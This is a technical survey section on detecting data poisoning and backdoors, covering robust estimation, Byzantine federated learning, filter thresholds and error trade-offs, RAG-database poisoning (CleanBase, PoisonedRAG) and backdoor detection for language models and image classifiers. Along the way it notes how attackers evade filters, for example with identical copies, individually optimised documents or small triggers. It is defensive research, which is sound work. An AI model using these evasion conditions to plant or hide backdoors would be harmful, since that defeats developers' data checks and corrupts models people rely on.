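Two datasets with the same share can also differ in how the attacker spread the poison. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared two cases in federated learning. In one, a fraction δ of the participants have entirely poisoned data. In the other, every participant has a fraction δ of poisoned data. Apart from constant factors, the best achievable error is

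δζ²/μ in the first case and δσ²/μ in the second.

ζ measures how much the honest participants differ from each other, σ measures the variation within one participant's data, and μ measures how steeply the model's error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If hospitals have very different patients, one fully poisoned hospital out of ten therefore does more harm than 10% poisoned records at each. This may be because a poisoned record in an otherwise honest hospital can be compared with genuine records from the same place, while a fully poisoned hospital can only be compared with other hospitals, which differ from each other even when they are honest.

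### When the assumed share is wrong

Some filters discard a fixed fraction β of the data, chosen to match the assumed malicious share. Simple counting shows what happens if the true share ε is different. When β is too low, the filter can't catch all the poison even if everything it discards is malicious, so

FAR ≥ 1 − β/ε.

When β is too high, the filter runs out of malicious items and has to discard benign ones, so

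FRR ≥ (β − ε)/(1 − ε).

If 20% of the data is malicious, a filter that discards 1% has a FAR of at least 95%, and one that discards 46% has an FRR of at least 32.5%. In the oilfield simulation, multi-Krum rejected many honest updates even when there were no attackers, because the assumed share of malicious updates was too high.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested the same range of mistakes on methods for estimating an average. The true malicious share was 20%, and the assumed share varied from 1% to 46%. Most methods' accuracy stayed about the same across that range, although one method got worse when the assumed share was too low. This tolerance helps someone who only wants the average, because discarding a third of the benign items needn't change it much. It helps less when the data will be used for training, because the discarded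 benign items are lost and a few hundred surviving malicious documents might still plant a backdoor even if they hardly affect an average.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) explain in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that a typical robust method takes an assumed share β of malicious data and guarantees an error of at most f(β), which grows with β. If β is lower than the true share, the method has no guarantee. This applies to many methods, including the spectral filter described in a later section, which takes ε as an input.

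Jain and colleagues found a simple way around the guess, which is to run the method with many values of β and compare the answers. Suppose the runs look like this:

| Assumed share β | Guaranteed error f(β) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 20 |

If the true share were 5% or less, all four guarantees would hold. The last two estimates would then be within 1 and 0.5 of the truth, and so within 1.5 of each other. They are 8.5 apart, so the true share must be above 5%. The first three estimates are compatible with each other, so the procedure picks the smallest β among them, 10%, and returns the estimate 11.5. Jain and colleagues proved that its error is at most three times what the method would guarantee if the true share were known, plus a small allowance for the gaps between the values tried.

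But the developer still doesn't know how accurate the answer is. The 10% in the example is not an upper limit on the true share, because the attacker may have arranged for the runs to agree. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) contains a proof that this uncertainty is very costly for the average of a single bell-curve quantity. With a known ε, the width of a valid error bar is of order 1/√n + ε for n items. With an unknown ε, it is of order

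1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term remains even if the data is clean, because the developer can't rule out an attack. To halve it, the developer has to raise the number of items, n, to its fourth power, for example from a million to 10²⁴. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to averages of long vectors when the malicious share is known to be at most 5%. It also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't reach even this slow rate. So a developer may be able to clean the data well but still have no way to show that it is clean.

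The comparison method also requires knowing how widely honest data varies. Jain and colleagues give an example where it fails, in which 90% of the items are 0 and 10% are 21. Either the honest items are all 0 and the rest are an attack, or there is no attack and the honest average is 2.1. The data don't favour either explanation. Web text has many small groups of unusual documents, so the same ambiguity will often arise when filtering it.

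### Going past one half with trusted data

Charikar and colleagues proposed two ways to learn when honest items are a minority. In one, which statisticians call list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is roughly right. If the honest fraction α is 20%, the list might have about five answers, one for each population that could be the honest one.

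The other approach, semi-verified learning, uses a trusted reference set to choose between the candidates. In the restaurant example, one review known to be honest is enough to decide which group to keep. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified items proportional to log m, so the set can be tiny. But the chosen candidate can only be as accurate as the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, which made the final answer inaccurate.

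Liu, Huang and colleagues skip the list. They consider federated learning with mostly Byzantine participants, where a server computes its own update X₀ from a few clean examples. The server first discards the most suspicious updates from participants. It then finds the directions in which the remaining updates still vary most. An attacker who drags the average far in some direction also tends to increase the variation in that direction, so these are the directions to distrust. The final update is

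μ̂ = P·X₀ + (I − P)·μ(S),

where μ(S) is the average of the remaining updates and P picks out the distrusted directions. In other words, the server relies on its own clean data where the participants disagree strongly and on the participants everywhere else.

Under additive contamination, where the attacker doesn't get to choose which honest updates to overwrite, the error is of order

(σ/√α)·(1/√N + 1/√n),

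for N clean examples and n examples per participant. Strong contamination replaces n with αn. Liu, Huang and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, so apart from constant factors no method can do better. The error doesn't grow with the number of model parameters d, as it did in earlier methods, but only if there are at least on the order of d/α participants. For a model with a billion parameters and 20% honest participants, that is about five billion.

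Their experiments used 500 participants, 400 of them Byzantine, and 50 clean examples. On a regression problem with 20 parameters, the method did about as well as older ones that also use clean data, and with 50 or 100 parameters it did better. The theorem requires more than 8/α distrusted directions, which is 40 here, but the experiments used five. The attackers sent either random noise or their true update with the sign reversed, so they weren't trying to beat this defence. The theorem covers attackers who know the algorithm and all the honest updates, but not the clean examples.

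Getting truly clean data may be the hardest part. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list image defences that assume the defender has between 100 and 10,000 verified images. They also cite tests in which the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the verified images were poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector worse than random. Checking the images by eye might not prevent this, since 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

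Drawing the reference set from the suspect data is therefore risky unless poison is rare. If ε is 1%, a random sample of 100 items contains at least one malicious item 63% of the time. If ε is 80%, the developer needs another source for the reference set.

Han and colleagues instead use a small set of images that experts have marked as clean or poisoned, and discard training images that resemble the poisoned ones. In tests against three attacks on CIFAR-10, their filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. That is a FAR of at most 4% and an FRR of roughly 1% or less. But the filter can only be used once someone has found examples of the attack.

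### Poisoned data and Byzantine workers

Participants in federated learning are called workers. A Byzantine worker can watch the honest updates and change its behaviour during training, while a worker with poisoned data can only use the data the attacker prepared beforehand. One might therefore expect protection against Byzantine workers to reduce accuracy more than protection against poisoned data alone.

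Farhadkhani and colleagues (journal version 2026) proved that assuming attackers can only poison data, rather than send arbitrary updates as Byzantine workers can, doesn't improve the order of the best guaranteed error on the training problem. If f of n workers have fully poisoned data, no method can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·ζ²/μ. Discarding the most extreme values before averaging achieves an error of the same order against f Byzantine workers. The result requires f to be clearly below n/2 and a loss function on which training can't get stuck at a bad solution, which real neural networks may not have.

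Performance on new data is different. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, studied how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes. An algorithm for which this change is small also does about as well on new data as on its training data. The method they analysed averages the n − f updates that are most consistent with each other. For convex losses, they proved that poisoned data adds instability of order f/(n − f), while Byzantine workers add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third or more. With 15 workers, and leaving out constant factors, this gives:

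| Malicious workers | Poisoned data | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

Poisoned data causes instability because a small change can alter which updates the method keeps. Suppose two honest workers report 0 and −1, a poisoner reports 0.99, and the method averages the closest pair. It averages 0 and 0.99 and moves in the positive direction. If changing one training example shifts the first report from 0 to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the method moves in the negative direction. Byzantine workers can do more damage because they can detect the change in the honest reports and switch to a completely different attack.

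If fewer than a third of the workers are malicious, nobody has proved whether the gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning is more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 workers with between one and seven attackers, and the Byzantine attack did more damage every time. The simulation used a problem built to match the proof, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a real model. Boudou and colleagues also note that the 2022 equivalence result for fabricated updates and fabricated data covers only plain averaging, not the robust methods a defender would use.

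Malicious text in a crawled corpus counts as data poisoning because its writers can't respond to individual training steps. For federated learning, Boudou and colleagues suggest making workers prove cryptographically that their updates come from a dataset they committed to in advance. A Byzantine worker could then only poison its dataset, but the server would still need a defence against that.

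## Choosing a score and a threshold

Choosing a score means guessing how poison will differ from benign data. With a poor score, no threshold will meet the error budget.

### Five standard scores

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five scores that together cover most ways of looking for outliers in a classifier's training data. In the table, x is an item's vector, y is its label, and μ_y is the centroid (the average vector) of the items with that label.

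| Score | Formula | Finds items that are |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | ‖x − μ_y‖ | far from the centre of their class in any direction |
| Slab | ∣(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)∣ | far from the centre of their class along the line between the two centroids |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its kth nearest neighbour | isolated |
| Training loss | error on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data | hard to fit along with the rest |
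| Low-rank subspace | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | unusual combinations of features |

Distance from the centroid and the slab score can disagree about which point is more suspicious. Suppose positive reviews average (2, 0) and negative ones (−2, 0), where the first number measures how favourable the wording is and the second measures length. One review labelled positive is at (2, 5), so its wording is typical but it is very long. Another, also labelled positive, is at (−1, 0) and reads like a complaint. The long review is more suspicious by distance from the positive centroid, at 5 compared with 3, but the mislabelled one is more suspicious by slab score, at 12 compared with 0. The mislabelled review is probably more harmful, since it trains the classifier to treat complaints as positive. But the slab score ignores length here, so a slab filter would miss an attack that relied on it.

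Training loss gives the same ranking as the slab score here, because a good classifier would get the long review right and the mislabelled one wrong. Koh and colleagues describe the two scores as similar for linear models, except that the loss score uses a direction learned from the data. But that data includes the poison, and a model that fits the poison well has a low loss on it.

For the low-rank score, the columns of V are the few directions that account for most of the data. If benign reviews always use "excellent" and "recommend" equally often, they all lie along the direction (1, 1). A review that uses each word ten times scores zero, while one that uses "excellent" once and doesn't use "recommend" scores about 0.7. The spectral score in the next section is used to find poison along the main direction, which this score can't detect.

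An attacker can easily evade the nearest-neighbour score by inserting copies of the same item. Koh and colleagues set k to 5, so if an attacker inserts six identical items, each has five neighbours at distance zero and appears normal.

### Documents that are too alike

*CleanBase* uses that weakness to find poisoned documents. An attacker who wants to control a RAG system's answer to a question usually inserts several documents about that question, so that the system retrieves more than one. Those documents tend to resemble each other more than benign documents do.

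The method converts each document to a vector and links it to its ten most similar documents. It then keeps only the links whose similarity is above

mean + z × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation come from a random half of the links and z is 2.5. Finally, it discards every document in a clique, which is a group of at least three documents that all have links to each other. The threshold does most of the work of protecting benign documents. Without it, the FRR was over 99%.

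*CleanBase* also contains a proof of an upper bound on each error. Let p be the chance that two unrelated documents are similar enough to pass the threshold, and r the same chance for two malicious documents about the same question. For N documents in total, M of them malicious, and k links per document, the bounds are

FRR ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + (k − 1)λe^λ + C(N − 1, k)·p^k + O(p²), with λ = Mp,

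FAR ≤ 1 − (1 − c)⁶·r³.

C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other documents, and c limits the chance that unrelated documents displace a malicious document's partners from its list of k. r is cubed because a group of three needs three links. The second bound requires at least three malicious documents per question, since one or two can't form a clique by themselves.

The first bound is only useful if p is tiny. In a database of 2.68 million documents with 500 malicious ones, the bound is about 1% if p is one in a million, but more than 100% if p is one in 100,000. *CleanBase* argues that p is below 1% if similarities follow a bell curve, but p would have to be far smaller than that for the bound to be useful. The FAR bound is loose too. Even if c is zero and 90% of the malicious pairs pass the threshold, it only guarantees a FAR below 27%.

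The measured rates are much better than that. Averaged over six databases, the FRR was below 2%. The FAR was at most 2.0% against five attacks that insert plain instructions, and 5.7% against a version of PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for RAG systems. The FAR rose to 34.2% against another version, which optimises each malicious document separately, making them less alike. An FRR of 1.8% in the database of 2.68 million documents still means discarding about 48,000 benign ones to find at most 500 malicious ones.

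The same method could find poisoned training documents that an attacker wrote from one template. But a crawled corpus contains many benign near-copies, such as reposted news stories, and a filter that discards whole cliques could remove every copy of a story.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores follow the same curve shifted to the right. The filter discards anything that scores above θ.

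| Distance between means | θ | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 (midpoint) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 25% | 1% |
| 6 | 3.00 (midpoint) | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 3.67 | 1% | 0.01% |

When the means are 3 apart, cutting FAR from 6.7% to 1% nearly quadruples FRR, but when they are 6 apart, the filter can reach a FAR of 1% with almost no false rejections. Doubling the distance between the means therefore reduces errors far more than any adjustment of θ, and a developer with a weak score should usually look for a better one before tuning the threshold.

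If both distributions are known, there is a best rule for deciding what to discard. Let p(x) be the probability of a value x among benign items and q(x) its probability among malicious ones. The rule is to discard x when the likelihood ratio is high:

q(x)/p(x) > t.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule with the same FRR has a lower FAR. The error budget determines t. Using the costs c_m for keeping a malicious item and c_b for discarding a benign one, the expected loss is lowest at

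t = (1 − ε)c_b / (ε·c_m).

For the two bell curves 3 apart, the likelihood ratio of malicious to benign is e^(3x − 4.5). It rises with the score x, so a threshold on the score is the best rule. If 250 of 100 million documents are malicious and both errors are equally bad, the ratio threshold t is about 400,000 and the best score threshold θ is 5.8, which keeps 99.7% of the malicious documents. The midpoint between the curves is the best threshold only if keeping a malicious document is about 400,000 times as bad as losing a benign one.

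A single threshold isn't always the best rule. Suppose an attacker writes every document from one template and all of them score between 1.0 and 1.1. To catch them, a threshold filter has to discard everything above 1.0, including 16% of the benign documents. The likelihood ratio is high only between 1.0 and 1.1, so the best rule discards only that band and loses 2.3% of the benign documents, but the developer has to know the band exists to use this rule.

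### Ways to set the threshold

The developer rarely knows the malicious distribution. Koh and colleagues' filters avoid the problem by discarding a fixed percentage of the data, such as the 5% of each class with the highest scores. This limits the loss of data in advance and needs no trusted examples, but the threshold then depends on the amount of poison. With the two bell curves 3 apart, discarding 5% of the data gives a FAR of 15% if 3% of the items are malicious and 51% if 10% are.

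*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) instead discards a fixed number of participants, m, in each round of federated learning. The participants adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and send the server the vectors that CLIP computes from their training images. A detector flags vectors that look as if they came from images containing a backdoor trigger, and the server leaves out the m participants with the most flagged vectors. When a quarter of participants were malicious, this reduced the backdoor's success rate on aircraft photographs from 93.9% to 7.6%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 32%.

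This rule works as long as malicious participants rank above honest ones, so the absolute values of the detector's scores don't matter. But the server needs m, or at least an upper limit on it, and if the value it uses is too high, it excludes honest participants, as multi-Krum did. The participants also supply the vectors, so a Byzantine one could presumably send vectors from clean images along with a poisoned update.

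A trusted reference set allows the developer to fix FRR in advance. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for language models that detect phishing, using a method that statisticians call conformal prediction. The developer scores n trusted items and then gives each new item the value

p = (1 + number of trusted items that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The filter discards the item if p is at most α, the FRR the developer is willing to accept. With 999 trusted documents and α at 1%, it discards a new document if fewer than ten trusted ones score at least as high. If the new document is benign and comes from the same source as the trusted ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of discarding it is at most 1%. This bound holds for any score and any sample size, but at α = 1% the filter needs at least 99 trusted items to discard anything.

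The guarantee limits the overall FRR but not the FRR for each group. It also doesn't limit FAR, because calibration doesn't change how the score ranks items. In the bell-curve example, an FRR of 1% comes with a FAR of 25%, and a score that separates clean from poisoned items less well would accept more poisoned items at the same FRR.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when a threshold set on clean data can stop an attack on a simple classifier that learns from one example at a time. If the centroid filter's sphere around either class is large enough to contain the origin, a simple attack succeeds quickly, because the attacker can repeatedly submit points near the origin that each move the classifier slightly in any chosen direction. If the sphere is small enough to exclude every point that would move the classifier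 towards the attacker's target, the attack fails however many poisoned examples are submitted, but the filter may also reject many clean examples. The filters worked well when the classes were far apart and the data had few dimensions, and less well on harder problems.

### Controlling the share of poison among accepted items

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, try to limit false acceptance without any examples of poison. Their filter screens the inputs that users send to a language model that may already have a backdoor, so it acts after training. It needs a score, a set of clean inputs and a large batch of new inputs to screen. It works in four steps:

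1. Score both sets, and estimate how common each score is among the clean inputs, ρ_c(w), and in the batch, ρ_mix(w).
2. Estimate the share π of the batch that is clean. Each new input gets a value between 0 and 1 for how clean it looks compared with the clean set. Clean inputs spread evenly over that range, so a tenth of them should be above 0.9. If 80 of 1,000 inputs are above 0.9, about 800 are clean and π is 80%.
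3. Calculate the probability that an input with score w is clean, L = π·ρ_c(w)/ρ_mix(w).
4. Accept inputs in order of L, highest first, for as long as the average of 1 − L among those accepted is at most a target α.

Suppose five inputs have L values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, and α is 10%. The average of 1 − L is about 7% for the first four and 16% for all five, so the filter accepts the first four.

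Hu and colleagues proved that the expected share of poison among accepted inputs is at most α plus an error that shrinks to zero as both sets grow. The proof assumes that the score distributions are smooth and that no poisoned input looks cleaner than the cut-off in step 2. If some poisoned inputs do look cleaner, the filter counts them as evidence of clean inputs, so it overestimates π and accepts too many inputs.

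They call the quantity they control the false acceptance rate, but it is the share of accepted inputs that are poisoned. FAR is the share of poisoned inputs that the filter accepts. If 20% of the batch is poisoned, accepting everything gives 20% on their measure and a FAR of 100%. On the same batch, a filter that keeps all the clean inputs can meet a 10% target on their measure while accepting 44% of the poisoned inputs.

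The difference matters even more for training data. If 250 of 100 million documents are malicious, a filter that discards nothing meets a target of 10%, or even 0.001%. Leaving only 25 of them would require an α of about 0.000025%, and step 2 would have to estimate the clean share of the corpus almost perfectly.

Two language models were tested with 20% of the inputs poisoned and a target poisoned share of 10%. The poisoned share exceeded the target in 13 of 48 combinations of model, score, dataset and attack, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. The filter usually accepted over 80% of the clean inputs, but only 55.5% in one case.

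A filter designed to limit FRR can still have a high FAR. In one comparison, two filters used the same underlying score against an attack that added a fixed sentence to restaurant and business reviews. The filter designed to limit FRR rejected 6.6% of the clean inputs and accepted about 97% of the poisoned ones, calculated from the reported averages. SAFER rejected 8.4% of the clean inputs and accepted about 22% of the poisoned ones. The first filter probably missed most of the poisoned inputs because their scores clustered in a narrow range below its threshold. SAFER can discard such a range because it compares how common each score is in the two sets.

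### Controlling the share of honest contributors among those discarded

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) limits the opposite mistake, rejecting honest participants. In decentralised learning, machines exchange updates with their neighbours instead of through a central server. Each machine has to decide which neighbours are Byzantine without cutting off too many honest ones.

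Every machine splits some of its data into two random halves and computes an update from each. A neighbour receives both updates, g₁ and g₂, and compares them with a robust average ĝ of the first updates from all its own neighbours. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

S = (g₁ − ĝ)·(g₂ − ĝ).

An honest machine's two updates differ from the average by independent random errors, so S is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a Byzantine machine's data consistently shifts its updates in one direction, both differences point the same way and S is large and positive.

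This symmetry makes it possible to set a threshold without any trusted examples. Suppose ten neighbours score above 5 and one scores below −5. Since honest scores are symmetric, about one of the ten is probably honest, so if all ten were discarded, the false discovery proportion (the share of discarded neighbours that are honest) would be roughly 10%. The method uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate of this proportion is no higher than a target α.

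Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the true proportion is at most slightly above α if each machine has enough data and enough Byzantine neighbours. They also proved that the method catches every Byzantine neighbour if the attackers' updates differ from honest ones by more than the chance errors, which is another separation assumption. All honest machines must have data from the same distribution. For machines with few Byzantine neighbours, the theorem instead limits the number of honest neighbours discarded to 2(log m)³ in a sufficiently large network of m machines. For 150 machines, this limit is about 250, which is more than the total number of machines.

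The image-recognition experiments used 150 machines, 20% of them Byzantine. The target proportion was also 20%, but the measured proportion ranged from 3.6% to 39.9% and exceeded the target in 5 of 18 cases. The final models were accurate despite this because the method caught essentially every Byzantine neighbour.

If 20% of neighbours are Byzantine and the filter catches them all, a false discovery proportion of 20%, meaning that 20% of what the filter discards is benign, corresponds to an FRR of about 6%. The same target becomes extremely strict when poison is rare. To meet it, a filter that finds all 250 malicious documents in a corpus of 100 million could discard only 62 benign ones, an FRR of 0.00006%. A target for the poisoned share of what the filter keeps is too easy to meet when poison is rare, so neither target can replace separate ones for FAR and FRR.

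### The lowest possible total error

However the developer sets the threshold, the overlap between benign and malicious items puts a floor under the sum of the two errors. Statisticians measure the difference between two distributions with the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The floor is

FAR + FRR ≥ 1 − TV.

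To prove it, let d(x) be the probability that the filter discards an item with value x. This covers ordinary thresholds, where d(x) is always 0 or 1, as well as filters that make random choices. FRR is the sum of p(x)d(x) over all x, and FAR is the sum of q(x)(1 − d(x)), so

FAR + FRR = Σ [d(x)p(x) + (1 − d(x))q(x)].

Each term is a weighted average of p(x) and q(x), so it can't be less than the smaller of the two. The total is therefore at least Σ min(p(x), q(x)). For any two numbers, |p − q| = p + q − 2·min(p, q). Since p and q each sum to 1, it follows that

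Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV,

which completes the proof. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same identity to detect backdoors in a language model while it is running. For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums.

A filter reaches the floor on the sum of its two error rates by discarding x exactly when q(x) is greater than p(x), which is the likelihood-ratio rule with t = 1. For the bell curves 3 apart, TV is 86.6%, so the floor is 13.4%. The midpoint threshold reaches this floor, with each error rate at 6.7%. A stricter threshold that cuts FAR to 1% raises the sum to 26%. For means 6 apart, the floor is 0.27%. A developer who wants both error rates at or below 1% needs a TV of at least 98%, which bell curves reach when their means are about 4.7 apart.

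Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved an equivalent lower bound on the error in deciding whether a whole dataset contains a backdoor. They treat both possibilities as equally likely, so the lowest possible error rate is half the minimum sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, or ½ − ½TV.

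If p and q describe whole documents, the floor applies to every filter that judges documents one at a time, but if they describe a score, it applies only to filters that use that score. Computing a score can lose differences between documents but can't create them, so the floor for a score is never lower than the floor for whole documents.

### Whether poison has to look different

One argument that the overlap can't be large is that poison has to differ from clean data to change the model. Koh and colleagues give this as the usual reason for discarding outliers. Khan and colleagues argue similarly that if a backdoor trigger shifts an image's vector far enough to fool the model, a detector should be able to detect the same shift.

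Their experiments support this for one kind of attack. A detector trained on one image collection, with triggers made by the method they were defending against, was over 90% accurate on five others. But in their formal argument, they assume only that each triggered image is some minimum distance from its own clean original, which the defender never sees. Suppose clean images are spread evenly between 0 and 100 on some scale and the trigger adds 5 to each image. Most triggered images still fall between 0 and 100, where clean images are common. TV is only 5%, so FAR and FRR add up to at least 95%.

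The chosen score may not show even a large difference between poisoned and clean data. *CleanBase* tested the same PoisonedRAG attack on the same database with three neural networks that turn documents into vectors. The FAR was 9.6% with one, 41.6% with another and 92.6% with the third. Keeping the best network but comparing vectors by their dot product instead of the angle between them raised the FAR from 9.6% to 91.4%, with an FRR of 3.3%, although the malicious documents were just as harmful. Those two error rates add up to nearly 95%, compared with 100% for discarding documents at random.

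Poisoned items may also differ from clean ones only as a group. Koh and colleagues point out that when an attacker coordinates the poisoned items, each can look normal by itself, as in the example of the six copies. Their effect on the model then depends on how many there are and how they combine, and a score for single items may not reflect either.

Finally, the defender may not know which difference to look for. For example, benign documents might be equally likely to be any of a trillion texts, while the attacker uses only a secret 1% of them. The TV between the two distributions is then 99%. A defender with the secret list could discard every text on it, with a FAR of zero and an FRR of 1%. Without the list, the defender can't distinguish any single poisoned document from a benign one.

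Pichler and colleagues proved that even a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly can do no better than guessing against some attack, if it doesn't know the attacker's distribution and the number of possible items is unlimited. This holds even when TV is close to 1, as long as the two distributions overlap slightly. When the number of possible items is finite, the training set has to grow roughly with the square root of that number for reliable detection to be possible. Colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels have 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so no real dataset is large enough. Pichler and colleagues note that detectors can still work against particular attacks, but each one has to assume something about the attacker, whether or not its designers state the assumption.

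## Removing a poisoned group that stands apart

Many filters assume that the poisoned items form a group. A backdoor trigger gives them something in common, so their average may differ from the benign average even if no single item looks unusual. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a filter for such groups and works out how far apart the two groups have to be for it to work.

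### The spectral filter

The filter works in six steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take one class, such as all the images labelled "bird", and record the values that a late layer of the model computes for each image. These values are the image's representation, R(x).
3. Subtract the class average R̄ and find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
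5. Discard the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images in a class.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The method trains a model on the poisoned data before filtering because learning the backdoor makes the poison easier to detect. A trigger may be a single pixel, which hardly changes the raw image. But a model that has learned the backdoor relies on that pixel to choose the label, so the pixel strongly affects the late layers. When Tran and colleagues applied the filter to the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect. In the learned representations, the poison stood out along v but not along a random direction. The lengths of the vectors didn't separate poisoned from clean images well either.

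### The 2018 experiments

The attackers in these experiments added a small coloured mark to images from one CIFAR-10 class and labelled them as another. They added 250 or 500 such images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The backdoor's success rate is the share of marked test images that the model assigns to the target class. These are five of the attacks with 250 images:

| Target class | Poisoned images left | Success before filtering | Success after | Model trained on clean data |
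|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 7 | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 0 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last column gives the attack success rate to aim for, since even a clean model sometimes mistakes a marked image for the target class. Filtering brought the rate close to this target in every case, and accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92% to 93%. In the bird attack the filter's FAR was 23%, but the 57 poisoned images it missed were too few to plant the backdoor again.

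The filter also missed the most poisoned images where the model had learned the backdoor least well, which makes sense if the separation comes from the model's reliance on the trigger. A weak backdoor can therefore leave behind poison that a model might still learn in a longer training run.

The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the published procedure discards images from all ten classes. With an assumed maximum of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are benign, which is an FRR of 7%, even though poisoned images make up at most 0.5% of the data.

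These were small images with simple triggers, and later attackers found ways to remove the separation in the learned representations. But the method is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, computes a similar score class by class.

### The separability lemma

Suppose that neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, and let Δ be the difference between the benign mean and the malicious mean. Tran and colleagues state that if the malicious share ε is below one half and

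‖Δ‖ ≥ σ√(6/ε),

then some threshold on the distance along v keeps both FAR and FRR below ε.

The proof starts with Chebyshev's inequality: at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of each group lies σ/√ε or more from its own mean. A threshold therefore works if its distance from each mean, measured along v, is slightly more than σ/√ε.

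The other half of the proof shows that v points roughly from one mean to the other. Along any direction u of length 1, the variance of the mixed data is

(1 − ε)·(benign variance) + ε·(malicious variance) + ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)².

The first two terms add up to at most σ². Along the line between the means, the third term alone is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since v is the direction with the most variance,

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)².

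Given the assumed gap, this implies that (v·Δ)² is at least two-thirds of ‖Δ‖². If v were nearly perpendicular to Δ, the right-hand side would be too small for the inequality to hold.

For ε = 5%, the smallest gap the lemma allows is 10.95σ, of which at least 9.95σ lies along v. In the worst case, the average of all the data is then 0.50σ from the benign mean and 9.45σ from the malicious mean. A threshold 4.97σ from the overall average is just over 4.47σ from each group's mean, barely enough for Chebyshev's inequality. Larger values of ε require a constant somewhat above 6. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

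The lemma guarantees that a good threshold exists, but the developer still has to find it. The items beyond it can make up almost 2ε of the data, since nearly all the malicious items and a similar number of benign ones may lie there. Discarding the top 2ε would therefore remove them all, but discarding the top 1.5ε might not. At ε = 5%, the benign items beyond the threshold could fill 4.75 of the 7.5 percentage points discarded, which would leave 45% of the poison in the data. The experiments produced no result that bad, but the lemma doesn't rule it out.

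It also treats the means and variances as exact. A version for finite datasets holds with probability at least 90%, but requires a gap of σ√(10/ε) and a number of items n of order d·log(n)/ε, where d is the length of the representation. Ignoring the constant factor, a representation of 1,000 numbers would need about 250,000 items at ε = 5% and about 24 billion at ε = one in a million.

### Large attacks leave survivors and small ones need a huge gap

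For a dataset of a million items, the lemma gives:

| Malicious share ε | Required gap | Malicious items | Survivors the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ | 50,000 | up to 2,500 |
| 1% | 24σ | 10,000 | up to 100 |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 1,000 | fewer than 1 |
| One in a million | 2,400σ | 1 | fewer than 1 |

When 5% of the documents are poisoned, the required gap is plausible, but the guarantee allows 2,500 poisoned documents to survive the filter, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The guarantee would be strong enough at smaller shares, but the required gap becomes implausibly large, about 1,500σ for 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million.

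The gap between the means has to grow as the poisoned group shrinks, even with better constants, because a smaller group adds less variance. The poison contributes about ε‖Δ‖² along the line between the means. If this doesn't exceed the benign variance, v may point in a different direction.

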